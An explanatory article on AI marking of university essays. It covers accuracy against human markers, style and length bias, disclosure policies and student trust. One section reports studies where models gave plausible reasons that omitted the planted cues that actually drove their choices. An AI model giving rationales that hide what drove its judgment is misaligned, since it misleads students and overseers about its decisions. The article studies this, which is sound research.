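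Part of the pattern would appear with any second marker. When a lecturer gives an essay 75, the essay is probably good, but the lecturer has probably also been a little generous, so a colleague marking it afresh would tend to give it less. The essays in this test averaged about 63.5. If two human markers correlated at 0.6 and spread their marks equally, an essay given 75 by one would get about 70 from the other. On the trend Corsi and colleagues report, the models' combined mark would be about 64. Ordinary variation between markers could therefore account for about five marks of the eleven-mark difference, and the models for the rest.

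**Length and vocabulary.** The researchers measured 33 features of each essay's language, including its length. Human marks were reliably related to five of them and the models' combined marks to 20. AI marks tended to be higher for longer essays and for those with more complex sentences, a wider vocabulary and more words that link ideas. Human marks were barely related to length, as they should have been if longer essays deserved higher marks for containing more.

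The phrase "style over substance" in the Cambridge headline still overstates the evidence. OpRaise describes most of the relationships as small. Averaging three models' marks removes some of the random variation that would otherwise hide a relationship, so the combined marks were bound to show more relationships. At Nottingham, most features were no more closely related to AI marks than to human marks.

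The human markers wrote between 100 and 200 words of feedback on average, and the models wrote three to eight times as much. The researchers showed examples of both to focus groups of 14 staff and 11 students. When the AI comments were as short as the human ones, participants found it hard to tell which was which. Once they knew, they disagreed about which was better. Some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. The comparison shows that AI feedback can pass for a lecturer's, but it does not show that the comments were accurate or would help students write better essays.

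### What a marker who never read the essays would score

The percentage of essays that AI and human markers put in the same degree class is hard to interpret without a baseline. One baseline is a marker who gives every essay an upper second without reading any. At Cambridge, this marker would match the human class for 53 per cent of the test essays, because that share had human marks in the 60s, while the models matched it for 63 per cent. At Manchester Metropolitan, the same marker would match 36 per cent and the models matched 35 per cent.

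Another measure of error, the root mean square, counts large misses more heavily than small ones. For an imaginary marker who gives everyone the university's average mark, it equals the standard deviation of the human marks: 9.0 at Cambridge, 11.2 at Manchester Metropolitan and 7.0 at Nottingham. The models' combined marks had errors of 7.3, 10.5 and 6.7. The imaginary marker has to know the average in advance, but the models also had help, because the prompts the researchers chose included the usual distribution of grades.

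Yet the models could distinguish better essays from worse ones to some extent, even at Manchester Metropolitan, where this did not increase the share of matching classes. The imaginary marker, who gives every essay the same mark, cannot rank them and has a kappa of zero, while the models' kappas ranged from 0.34 to 0.61. A university testing a marking tool should ask for the ranking and the errors at each level of the scale as well as the headline percentage.

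### Other essays, longer chats and newer models

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, *Assessment & Evaluation in Higher Education*, August 2026) found the same bunching when GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. The models tended to give about 16 marks more than the human marker to an essay the human had given 50, and about 13 fewer to one the human had given 80. Only one academic had marked each essay, and the researchers had picked essays from across the range of marks, so here too some of the difference will be due to luck in the original marking.

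Overall marks hid larger differences on individual criteria. For most combinations of model and prompt, the average overall mark was within about five marks of the human average, but one combination's marks for "content" averaged 16 too high. A student who used those criterion marks to decide what to work on would have been misled even if the total was about right.

The marks also depended on whether the essays shared a chat, which a lecturer might never think about. GPT-5.1 Instant's overall marks averaged 62.5 when it received only the rubric and an essay, and 73.4 when it received the same rubric and the essays followed one another in a single chat. Kay and colleagues could not explain the rise, but earlier essays and marks stay in a chat and can affect later marks.

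Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, tested whether an AI's marks change when its earlier marking stays in the conversation. At the City University of Hong Kong, they had Grok 4.1 Fast mark 50 reading reports by graduate students in software engineering. It marked the reports separately, then in alphabetical order of file name and in reverse, keeping all the earlier marking in the conversation for both ordered runs. In both orders, the marks differed significantly from those given separately. The marks did not differ significantly overall between the two orders, but individual reports changed rank. The two rankings agreed less with each other than repeated separate runs did, so a student's rank could depend partly on their file name.

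Zhou and colleagues also found that separate marking was best at picking out the weakest reports. This evidence is thin, since their percentages are consistent with counts of five, four and three reports out of twelve. Human markers drift as well. With a model, the simple remedy is to start a new session for each piece of work, but a lecturer using a vendor's tool may not know whether the tool does this.

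Developers replace models faster than researchers can finish studying them, and more capable ones have appeared since all these tests. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tested somewhat later versions, including ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 28 exam scripts in discrete mathematics. They first told the models to follow the rubric strictly, and the marks were too harsh. A second prompt, which allowed more partial credit, brought every model closer to the human marks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the exam total fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, but its correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. With so few scripts, the drop in correlation could be due to chance. They also wrote the second prompt after seeing how the first performed, which makes its success less surprising.

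This evidence comes from mathematics answers, so it is of little help in judging whether the newest models still bunch essay marks. They may have improved a great deal. To find out, a university would have to test its intended model on its own marked essays, and test again when the vendor changes the model.

### An essay two marks short of a first

Small errors matter most near a class boundary. In an invented example, a model marks the same essay many times and its marks average 68. A first starts at 70. Single runs vary around the average with a standard deviation of 4, so about two-thirds of them fall between 64 and 72. If the variation follows the usual bell-shaped curve and marks need not be whole numbers, the boundary lies

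(70 − 68) ÷ 4 = 0.5 standard deviations above the average,

and about 31 per cent of runs will land beyond it. Nearly a third of the time, the student would get a first because of which run the lecturer happened to use.

Averaging several runs makes the mark less likely to cross the boundary. The average of four independent runs has a standard deviation of 4 ÷ √4 = 2. The boundary is then one standard deviation away, and the chance of crossing it falls to about 16 per cent.

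Averaging several runs makes a mark steadier but does not correct a bias. Suppose that experienced markers who discussed the essay would settle on 71, and that the model marks everything three marks too low. Its marks again average 68, so the chance of crossing the first-class boundary is unchanged, but crossing it is now the right result. The student has a 31 per cent chance of getting the deserved first from one run, a 16 per cent chance from the average of four, and practically no chance from the average of a hundred.

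A standard deviation of 4 is too high for most overall marks. When Kay and colleagues ran each model five times on 15 essays, the typical standard deviation of the overall mark was about 1.5 for GPT-4o and 2 for GPT-5.1 Instant, though it reached about 5 on single criteria. The three models in the psychology study gave almost the same marks every time. With a standard deviation of 2, a single run in the first example would cross the boundary only 16 per cent of the time. Bias is therefore the larger worry, and getting the same mark from a second run does not show that the mark is unbiased.

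Using several different models to mark an essay gives limited protection against error, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the psychology study, all three models erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of essays, compared with an expected 19 per cent if their errors were independent. After allowing for the human mark, the errors of any two models correlated at about 0.75. At that level, averaging the three models' marks narrows the spread of errors by about 9 per cent, compared with 42 per cent if the errors were independent. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers.

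A bias that is the same for everyone is fairly easy to correct once it has been measured. Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 to every mark Claude gave, and its average error fell from 7.4 to 6.7. They could do this only because they had essays that people had marked. Having a lecturer reread every essay near a boundary would also help, unless the lecturer defers to the model's mark. But this would miss an essay that deserves 75 and gets 64, because 64 is not near a boundary.

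### Whether some groups of students lose more marks

A bias that affects only some students is harder to find. Corsi and colleagues cite Kwako and Ormerod (2024) and Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that machine scores varied with the writer's gender, race and first language. The bias was strongest when the models correctly inferred these characteristics from the text itself, so removing students' names from their essays would not remove it. Williamson also reports that studies have found AI marking to perform differently across demographic groups.

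One way AI marking could disadvantage some groups of students is through sensitivity to vocabulary and sentence structure. A student writing in a second language may make a good argument in short, plain sentences and lose marks that a more fluent writer would keep. OpRaise warns that AI marking may affect some groups more than others. It bases this warning on how the models respond to language and on their uneven results across universities, not on a comparison of marks between groups. The risk is plausible for university essays, but nobody can yet say how many marks students lose because of it.

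Bias is difficult to measure because a lower average mark for one group does not by itself show it. Researchers can compare students from different groups whose essays received the same human mark, but this will miss any prejudice that the human markers share. They can also rewrite an essay in plainer English, without changing its argument or evidence, and have the model mark both versions. A difference would show that the wording had affected the mark. Whether that is unfair depends on the criteria. The history module's rubric has no criterion for vocabulary, so richer vocabulary alone should earn no marks there, but it might properly earn several on a course that teaches academic English.

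## Whether the stated reasons for a mark explain it

A history student who gets 58 and asks why may want to know what caused the mark, what justifies it, or what to do next time. The cause is whatever led the marker or the model to produce 58. A justification gives reasons from the criteria and the essay why the work deserves 58, however the marker or model arrived at it. Advice can be separate from both. For example, "Read two more historians before you start writing" may be good advice even if the essay lost most of its marks for poor structure.

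Saying that an essay was two days late gives both the cause of a late penalty and the justification for it. Ofqual's 2020 formula gave only the cause of a student's A-level grade.

A language model can also give reasons that justify a mark but don't fully explain it. Suppose it gives an essay 58 partly because the sentences are short and the words plain, and then writes that the student relied on one historian and neglected taxation. Both criticisms are true and matter under the rubric, and a lecturer could defend a 58 with them. But the model would have given 63 if the student had made the same points in more elaborate prose, so the faults it listed did not cause the five-mark difference.

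A rationale is the text a model writes to support its mark. It is faithful if it reports what caused the mark, and plausible if it convinces the reader. The student can judge only whether it is plausible.

### How a model produces its reasons

When a prompt asks for the mark before the comment, the written reasons cannot have caused the mark, because the model had not yet written them. If random sampling had produced a mark of 62 instead of 58, the model would have gone on to justify 62 from the same essay. The comment may still be right about the cause, since the features of the essay that lowered the mark can also shape the comment, but the procedure does not ensure this.

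Asking the model for its reasons before the mark allows them to affect the mark, because they become part of the text from which the model calculates it. But the essay is also part of that text, so its length or vocabulary can affect the mark without appearing in the reasons. The same is true of the long reasoning that many current models write before they answer. Training may make this problem worse, because developers reward models for answers that people rate highly, and someone rating an explanation can tell whether it is convincing but cannot see what caused the mark.

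In some systems, the model that sets the mark does not provide the reasons for it. *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2027) describes one that Stockholm University researchers built for short answers in a master's course on data mining. One model sets the mark, and a larger one writes feedback based on the lecture slides and transcripts. The developers split the work because the marking model's own feedback was often unreliable or invented. The larger model's comments may well help students more, but it has no access to the calculation that produced the mark, so it could give the actual cause only by luck.

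### Experiments with planted cues

Nobody can simply read the cause of a model's answer from its billions of parameters, so researchers change one thing in the prompt and check whether the answer changes. If it does, and the model's stated reasons leave out what the researchers changed, those reasons are at best incomplete.

In the best-known early experiment, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option (A). On the next question, the models often chose (A) even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Both models are now obsolete, but in 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models that reason at length before answering, and put hints about the answer in the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude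 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent.

Choosing the better of two pieces of writing is closer to marking. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on this task, using short stories and answers to factual questions. Each text had an invented label saying who wrote it or when. In 100 pairs of factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950, but 42 times when the dates were swapped. At least 30 of its choices therefore depended on an invented date. Both models explained their choices by citing qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and never mentioned a label.

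*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six models, found two exceptions. When judging factual answers, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46 per cent of its reasons and Qwen3 235B in 57 per cent. Swapping the dates still moved their choices by 37 and 32 percentage points, so acknowledging the influence did not remove it. When the two models judged stories, they mentioned the dates in 0 and 5 per cent of cases, though the dates still moved their choices by about 30 points. The other four models almost never mentioned the dates for either kind of text.

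A university can remove similar cues from a marking prompt, such as a student's name, a file name or an earlier mark, but it cannot remove an essay's length or vocabulary. These experiments also used models that are no longer the best available. Newer models may give reasons that more faithfully reflect what influenced them, or reasons that are just more convincing, and nobody can tell which by reading the reasons.

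Models seem to be less influenced by who wrote a text when they record their evidence before reaching a verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), five small open models compared summaries, first with false labels for who had written them and then with the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, the models changed between 76 and 85 per cent of their verdicts after seeing the true labels. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, much as a rubric would, made almost no difference. When they had to quote passages under each criterion before scoring from those fixed notes, they changed only 5 to 22 per cent.

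That is a large improvement, though the study gives no confidence intervals. The models also chose which passages to quote, so the notes could have been selective. It is still an easy precaution for a lecturer to take.

### Experiments on scoring

Williamson reports that Naismith and colleagues also warned in 2023 that GPT-4's stated reasons might be rationalisations of marks that were really based on biasing features of the text. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, used a statistical measure of text similarity to compare the reasons that people and models gave for their scores. Such a comparison can help to locate disagreements, but a model can give the same reasons as a human marker and still have reached the mark in another way.

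Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) checked this more directly in *From Scoring to Explanations*. Nine language models scored transcripts of primary-school maths lessons from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. In a separate prompt, the models named the ten most influential sentences. The researchers then deleted those sentences and had the models score the transcripts again. Deleting all ten moved the average score by about 0.2 points or less for eight of the models, and by 0.4 for the largest, Qwen3 235B.

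Deleting random sentences changed the average score by less than 0.1 in the three language models tested, so the named sentences tended to matter somewhat more. The averages may also understate the effects of deleting individual sentences, because increases and decreases in the score cancel out.

Rationales often go through the rubric criterion by criterion, which suggests that the model assessed each criterion separately. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, examined the internals of 25 small open models to see whether they scored answers this way. They took good answers from an English test for college students in Taiwan and had another model make each one worse on a single criterion, such as grammar. Two trained raters identified the damaged criterion in all 104 altered answers.

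For each criterion, the researchers compared the intermediate numbers a scoring model calculated for the original and damaged versions of answers. They then added the average difference back while the model scored a damaged answer, and for most criteria the score rose. But an adjustment that matched the damaged criterion raised the score by an average of only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, on scales that go up to 5 or 6. If the criteria had worked separately, the grammar adjustment would have helped an answer with damaged grammar far more than the vocabulary adjustment did.

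If this is also true of the models lecturers use, a comment such as "strong structure, weak referencing" could be accurate about the essay but wrong about how the model reached the mark. It is far from certain that the finding applies to them, because the 25 models had no training in following instructions, the largest had about 10 billion parameters, and most agreed only modestly with human raters. Huang and colleagues also note that human raters let their overall impression of an essay influence their scores on separate criteria, and the models may have reproduced this effect.

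### Rewriting an essay in plainer words

Universities can also use the plain-English rewrite, which can reveal bias, to test a marking tool's rationales on their own essays. Changing the vocabulary makes sense given the Cambridge-led study's findings on style.

Someone rewrites the history essay in plainer words. For example, "The Crown's fiscal exigencies precipitated the summoning of Parliament" becomes "The king needed money, so he called Parliament". Two historians confirm that the argument and evidence are the same. The model then marks each version ten times, always in a new session, and someone checks all 20 rationales for any mention of vocabulary or style.

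Suppose the original averages 64 and the plain version 60, and single runs have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much chance variation to expect in it, is

2 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.9 marks.

The four-mark gap is more than four times as large as the variation between runs, so that variation is very unlikely to explain it. If the rationales for the plain version cite thin evidence, a fault both versions share, and never mention the wording, they omit something that lowered the student's mark by four.

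The university also needs a control, in which someone rewrites the essay in different but equally elaborate words. If the mark falls for this version too, the cause may be clumsiness introduced by rewriting. Several dozen essays from across the range of marks would be much more convincing than one, because a single rewrite can go wrong in ways nobody notices.

Even a clear result would not show that the stated reasons had no influence, since thin evidence may have lowered the marks of both versions by ten. The test also cannot fully separate words from content, because "constitutional" and "political" differ in meaning, and a plainer word may lose a distinction that a historian would reward. A rationale might refer to the wording indirectly, by calling the argument "less precise", and readers will disagree about whether that counts as a mention. If the mark does not change, the university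 has some evidence that vocabulary is not a hidden cause, but none about length or the student's conclusions.

The same method can test other suspicions. Williamson notes that, without further evidence, nobody could tell whether a system had based its mark on only the first half of an answer. Replacing the second half with nonsense would be one way to check.

Published experiments cover parts of this test. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 20 essay questions in standard academic English, then rewrote them informally with the same content. They told two open models to ignore grammar and style, but the informal versions lost an average of 1.9 points out of 10 from Llama 3.3 70B and 1.2 from Qwen 2.5 72B. Versions with phrasing typical of non-native speakers lost 1.35 and 0.9 points respectively. In mathematics and programming,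 answers changed in the same ways lost few or no points. Slang is a bigger change than plainer vocabulary, so the penalties in a test like the one above may be smaller. But the result shows that lecturers cannot rely on telling a model to ignore style.

In *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026), DeepSeek R1 often praised word choice in its reasoning about well-regarded writing. But replacing sophisticated words with common ones in five famous literary passages ("spiteful" became "mean") lowered its scores by only 0.4 points out of 10, while breaking up the sentences lowered them by 2.8. The model recognised several well-known works in the study, which may have raised their scores. A student who relied on similar praise would spend time on vocabulary when sentence structure mattered far more to the score.

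### Four remedies and their weaknesses

Williamson's paper for Ofqual discusses four ways to deal with marks that nobody can explain. One is to use only systems that experts can follow, or at least to limit the part that they can't. In one hybrid design, a neural network first estimates qualities that people understand, such as how well an essay uses evidence, and a simpler system turns the estimates into a mark. The second step is easy to explain, but the network's estimate for "evidence" may be as hard to explain as the mark would have been. Such systems also generally need marked answers, which a lecturer with a new essay question would not have. The objection that explainable systems are less accurate is weaker, since some researchers call it a myth that opaque systems are always more accurate.

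Ferrara and Qunbar suggested a lower standard of explainability in 2022. They would accept a system at least as accurate as human markers if "significant portions" of the features it uses are explainable and relevant to what the exam assesses. Developers could probably meet that standard, but nobody has settled what counts as a significant portion. Suppose marks have a standard deviation of 8 and the explainable features account for 80 per cent of their variance. The unexplained part has a standard deviation of 8 × √0.2 = 3.6 marks, which is enough to move many essays across a class boundary. A general-purpose chatbot also has no ready-made list of features to inspect.

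A third approach leaves the model unchanged and analyses its marks afterwards. According to Williamson, it is the only one of the first three that suits a general-purpose model with no special training for marking. Saliency methods estimate how much each word or sentence contributed to a mark. SHAP, one of the best known, averages the difference a sentence makes when it is added to different combinations of the others. Suppose a model gives an essay 50 without sentences A and B, 54 with A alone, 52 with B alone and 58 with both. Adding A raises the mark by 4 when B is absent and by 6 when B is present, so SHAP credits A with the average, 5. B likewise gets 3, and together they account for the full rise of 8. An essay with 100 sentences has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so in practice the software has to estimate the averages.

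Even when such figures are correct, they don't give the reasons for a mark. A student who learns that the sentence about taxation added five marks still doesn't know what was good about it. The Stockholm system highlights influential words for the teacher, but its importance scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a word raised or lowered the mark. Its method also requires access to the model's parameters, which commercial providers usually withhold. Lottridge and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, judged in 2024 that saliency methods could not yet explain AI marks satisfactorily.

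Bueno and colleagues are more optimistic, and conclude that SHAP is more faithful than the sentences language models name. But they calculated the SHAP values for smaller models trained on the scoring task, and even the best of these was barely more accurate than giving every transcript the same middling score, so the explanations may be faithful to scorers that are not worth using. The largest effect in their basic deletion test also came from sentences that a language model, Qwen3 235B, had picked for itself.

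The most thorough remedy is to redesign the assessment and its marking together. Experts decide what good performance looks like, what behaviour would show it, which tasks would bring out that behaviour, and which features of an answer should raise or lower the mark. This builds an explanation of the mark into the design, but it restricts what a university can assess. A history department might have to replace its open essay question with narrower tasks, and a student with a good but unforeseen argument could get no credit for it.

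### Human markers also rationalise

People who favour AI marking can fairly reply that human markers rationalise too, sometimes filling in the rubric to fit a mark they have already chosen. On this view, the student does not need to know what caused the mark. If a comment says the essay omits taxation, the student can check whether that is true, regardless of who or what wrote the comment.

Human markers' reasons can be poor. *Dear DfE… Show Your Workings* (Crone, 2025) describes a student who gets 52 per cent for twelve weeks' work, with the comment "Good structure. Engage more critically". Crone, a law student at the University of Reading, wants every mark to come with short reasons linked to the criteria, which would be an improvement whoever does the marking. Crone also hopes that AI feedback tools will "reveal the thinking behind a mark, or its absence". These tools can give reasons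 that match the rubric, but if a lecturer set the mark, the tools have no access to the lecturer's thinking.

Philosophers disagree about whether critics hold AI to a double standard. Zerilli and colleagues claimed in 2019 that neural networks are not substantially more opaque than people. Maclure replied in 2021 that this compares a machine with a person acting alone, whereas institutions such as courts have procedures designed to catch individuals' errors and biases. Maclure's argument is weaker for university coursework than for courts, since about three-quarters of the essays in the Westminster example had only one reader. A university could also build similar checks around a model.

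Adams defended human decisions differently in 2023, arguing that shared social norms help people understand them. A student knows roughly what historians value and what mistakes a tired one might make. An AI rationale is written in the same language as a historian's comments, which encourages the student to assume that a similar process produced the mark.

A comment on an essay may be true and still fit many different marks. Nearly every undergraduate essay, for example, could use more evidence. A lecturer can check for this by telling a model that an essay got 58 and asking for reasons, then starting a new session, telling it that the same essay got 68 and asking again. If both sets of reasons are true and convincing, neither justifies its mark. A justification has to show why the essay deserves 58 and not 68, by comparing it with the rubric's level descriptions or with other essays. If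 the essay relied on a single historian, but another essay with the same fault got 64, that fault alone cannot explain the difference.

The cause of a mark also matters to a student who wants to know what to do next. Suppose an essay lost four marks for its plain prose, but the feedback is to find more evidence. Doing so may make the student a better historian and even earn a higher mark, but the next essay will still lose marks for its wording.

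Legal rights to an explanation aside, a justification that can be checked against the essay is usually enough to answer one student's complaint, provided that a competent person has read the essay and would also give it 58 for those reasons. The university needs to know more about what caused the marks, because all 120 rationales could be true of their essays even if the model marked down everyone who wrote plainly. To find out, the university would have to rewrite some essays in a different style and have the model mark them again, or require the vendor to do so.

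## What students are told about AI marking

A university that ran such tests would know far more about its marking tool than its students do, and it could tell them four things. For the history essay marked 64, it could disclose that the marker used AI. It could say at which step, since a model may have proposed the mark or only tidied the lecturer's comments. It could describe the set-up, meaning the model and its version and the prompt, including any rubric or sample essays. It could also report the model's performance, for example that on 150 earlier essays from the module its marks differed from the lecturers' by an average of five, and were too low for the best work.

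A notice that says only "AI-assisted" could refer to a spelling check or to a mark that the lecturer accepted without opening the essay. Students need to know which step used AI and, if the model influenced the mark, how well it performs. Few will want the prompt unless they dispute the result. The lecturer needs the performance figures most, because a lecturer who knows that the tool pulls marks towards the middle will not take its 64 as a sign that an essay falls short of a first. An external examiner needs to know how the tool was set up and to see the model's proposed marks next to the final ones, because final marks alone do not show whether lecturers overruled the tool. A regulator would want results across modules and groups of students, and evidence that the university tested the version it uses, but has little use for the prompt behind one essay.

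EDUCAUSE Review's *From Prompt to Practice*, written for people who use AI to produce course materials, separates disclosure from documentation. Disclosure is a short statement for outsiders, and documentation is an internal record of prompts, outputs, model version and date. The same division would suit marking. Students can have a brief notice, provided the university keeps a fuller record that someone can use to check whether the notice was true and to review a mark that a student disputes.

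### What universities ask staff to disclose

Since September 2024, the University of Birmingham has let staff use AI in marking, moderation and feedback if they get permission first. Its *Student-facing Module Statement on AI Marking and Feedback* sets out what students should be told about this. Newer rules include the University of Exeter's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Marking and Feedback*, from May 2026, and the *LSE Principles and Guidance for AI-assisted Marking & Feedback*, which Gordon and Walker (2025) proposed for a pilot year at the London School of Economics (LSE). In Australia, the University of Melbourne's *Using AI for student assessment and feedback* gives students a choice as well as information. The University of Minnesota offers advice rather than policy.

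| University | What students should learn | What might remain for a later check |
|---|---|---|
| University of Birmingham | Why and how staff use AI, that staff are responsible for every mark, and what happens to students' data | The permission, the statement to students, and samples of work and marks for external examiners |
| University of Exeter | Any use of AI in marking or feedback | The department's agreement, and a tick-box declaration if the marker uses one |
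| University of Melbourne | Which tools staff will use, for what, and how to opt out | An associate dean's endorsement, the statement and the consent forms |
| University of Minnesota | Which tool, how the instructor set it up, and how the instructor checks it | The course policy and students' consent |
| LSE (Gordon and Walker) | When and how staff use AI | Whatever staff sent their students |

These records would show that someone approved the use of AI, or that students heard about it, but they would do little to explain why one essay got 64. In their guidance, Exeter, Melbourne, Minnesota and LSE do not tell staff to keep the prompt, the model version or the mark the model proposed. Melbourne comes closest, because staff must ensure that prompts are "well understood and managed", but a lecturer could do that and then delete them. Birmingham's samples at least give an external examiner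 real essays to read, but the examiner cannot see what the lecturer changed unless the samples include the model's output.

In Exeter's suggested declaration, the marker ticks boxes to say that AI checked the spelling and grammar, kept the tone constructive or confirmed "mapping to the marking criteria", with another box for anything else. The form has no field for the model's name or its performance. It also assures students, in the past tense, that a person has approved all the feedback, but Exeter suggests sharing it well before marking begins, when this can only be a promise. Exeter is much firmer about the marking itself. A human subject expert must read the student's work, which would rule out the 90 unread essays in the Westminster example.

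Birmingham's sample statement, from a skills award outside the degree programmes, is more specific. It names the model (GPT-4), explains why it is used and promises that staff will still review every submission. But it says that work "may be uploaded", so students cannot tell from the statement whether the tool analysed their own submission.

Melbourne's opt-out lets students rely solely on staff judgment, and lecturers can attach a standard consent form to the assignment in Canvas, the university's learning management system. However, staff need no approval for tools already in the university's main software suite, such as Gradescope. A student's choice may therefore depend on how the university acquired the software rather than on how much it affects the mark. If a vendor adds generative AI to a tool already in the suite, it is unclear from the guidance whether students can refuse it. The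 University of Minnesota also advises letting students choose a human reader, and it asks instructors to plan how those who refuse AI will get equivalent feedback.

Minnesota also urges great caution about using AI to assign grades, but accepts AI as a supplement to an instructor's feedback. AI feedback can still easily influence the grade if a lecturer reads it before deciding on a mark. Minnesota partly addresses this by telling instructors to explain how AI feedback may inform the final grade.

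Universities disagree about what counts as AI use. Grammar checking is the first box on Exeter's form, but LSE lecturers can run feedback through a tool such as Grammarly without it counting as AI-assisted marking. LSE's exemption is sensible, since students would soon learn to ignore notices if they received one for every spelling check. For uses that do count, the lecturer demonstrates the process to students in advance in three of the seven scenarios that Gordon and Walker describe.

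In Jisc's *Ethics, in Principle and Practice* (2026), a report on a pilot in colleges and universities, a participant at Swansea University suggested traffic-light labels. Green could mean no AI, and amber could mean that an educator had reviewed and extensively edited AI feedback. Red could mean a quick human check or, in another version, no human marker at all. Students would especially want to know which, so a university would have to choose one meaning. Participants also wanted staff to write down, before using AI, why they needed it, who would benefit and how they would manage the risks. This would be a useful record of the decision to use AI, but not of individual marks.

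Some universities give lecturers more discretion over what they tell students. *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?*, an article in Felix, Imperial College London's student newspaper, reports that the college has no enforceable rules on how staff must inform students. Robert Chatley has used language models at Imperial to assess weekly coding exercises in a compulsory module with about 230 students. An ordinary algorithm turns the models' output into marks, which make up a small part of the module credit. Chatley compared the tool with human marking from earlier years and found that, where they differed widely, the tool was usually right. Students would benefit from being told this result and the number of cases it is based on.

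### Students who found out by accident

*The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren't happy about it* (Hill, 2025), published in *The New York Times* in May 2025, describes two cases in which students discovered AI use that nobody had told them about. In one, Ella Stapleton, a final-year student at Northeastern University in Boston, found an instruction to ChatGPT in her business professor's lecture notes. The course syllabus banned students from using AI without permission. Stapleton made a formal complaint and asked for a refund of her tuition fees for the course, which were more than $8,000. After several meetings, officials refused the refund the day after her graduation ceremony. The professor, Rick Arrowood, had put existing materials through three AI tools and noticed flaws in the results only when the university asked about them. He now thinks professors should tell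 students when and how they use AI. Northeastern had only recently issued a formal policy, which requires staff to attribute AI use and check the output.

The other case was about marking. Marie, a student at Southern New Hampshire University who gave only her middle name, got an A for a three-page anthropology essay. The professor had accidentally pasted an exchange with ChatGPT into the comments, including the rubric and a request for "really nice feedback". Marie concluded that the professor had not read the essay. The professor told her that she did read her students' work and used ChatGPT as a guide, which the university allowed. A university vice-president pointed to guidelines that forbid staff to use such tools in place of "authentic, human-centric feedback". When a second professor also appeared to have used ChatGPT for feedback, Marie moved to another university.

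Marie accidentally saw part of the prompt and the rubric, so she learned more about the set-up than she would have from Exeter's form. She still could not tell whether anyone had read her essay, which was what she most wanted to know.

Stapleton's complaint that her professor forbade what he did himself is common. *How does GenAI affect trust in teacher-student relationships?*, a study based on concept maps and interviews, found that students felt a lack of "two-way transparency". They had to declare their own use of AI, and sometimes hand over their chat records, while their teachers' grading remained unclear to them. Students can also suspect AI use without finding a stray prompt, as an MBA student did when complaining about supposed AI feedback.

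### How disclosure affects trust

Some of the professors Hill contacted kept quiet about using AI because students are sceptical of it, and research supports their concern. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, and disclosing AI use lowered trust in every one. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an account from the University of Arizona, where both researchers work, reports that students' trust fell by 16 per cent when they learned that a professor used AI for grading. Trust also fell when the disclosure added that a person had reviewed the output, but it fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it.

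Students may trust a professor less but still value the comments. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*, recruited 91 psychology students at a UK university and analysed responses from 82. Each student saw three sets of comments on their own statistics answer: one from a teaching assistant, one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one by the teaching assistant that Claude had revised. They rated the comments from 1 to 5 without knowing the sources, then again after learning them. They also rated how credible each source was.

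| Source of feedback | Usefulness, before and after disclosure | Genuineness, before and after disclosure | Credibility of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistant | 3.17, 3.25 | 3.19, 3.32 | 4.18 |
| AI | 4.12, 4.03 | 4.11, 3.67 | 3.28 |
| Assistant, revised by AI | 4.03, 3.99 | 3.82, 3.84 | 4.04 |

Students still found the AI comments useful after learning where they came from. The only significant change was that they thought the comments less genuine. They considered the teaching assistants the most credible source but rated their comments the least useful. The combined version did well on everything, but a person had assessed the work before the model worked on the comments. The result is therefore not evidence for the reverse arrangement, in which a model drafts the feedback and a busy lecturer approves it.

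Larger studies also show that students prefer human feedback. In *Who Gives Feedback Matters* (Nazaretsky, Mejia-Domenzain and Swamy, 2025), 472 students in a range of subjects rated AI feedback lower once they knew its source. Henderson and colleagues surveyed students at four Australian universities. Student Voice AI's *Students use generative AI for feedback but trust teachers more* gives the number of relevant respondents as 6,960. Students generally found both AI and teacher feedback helpful but trusted their teachers' feedback much more.

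When only the label changes, the results are less consistent. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) gave 27 computing students two tutoring sessions by text and told them that one was with a person and the other with AI. A human tutor conducted both. Students gave the session labelled as human somewhat higher ratings for enjoyment and connection, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a study of 27 people could easily miss a moderate effect. Some earlier experiments that they review found that students trusted the provider more when it was labelled as AI, and others found the opposite.

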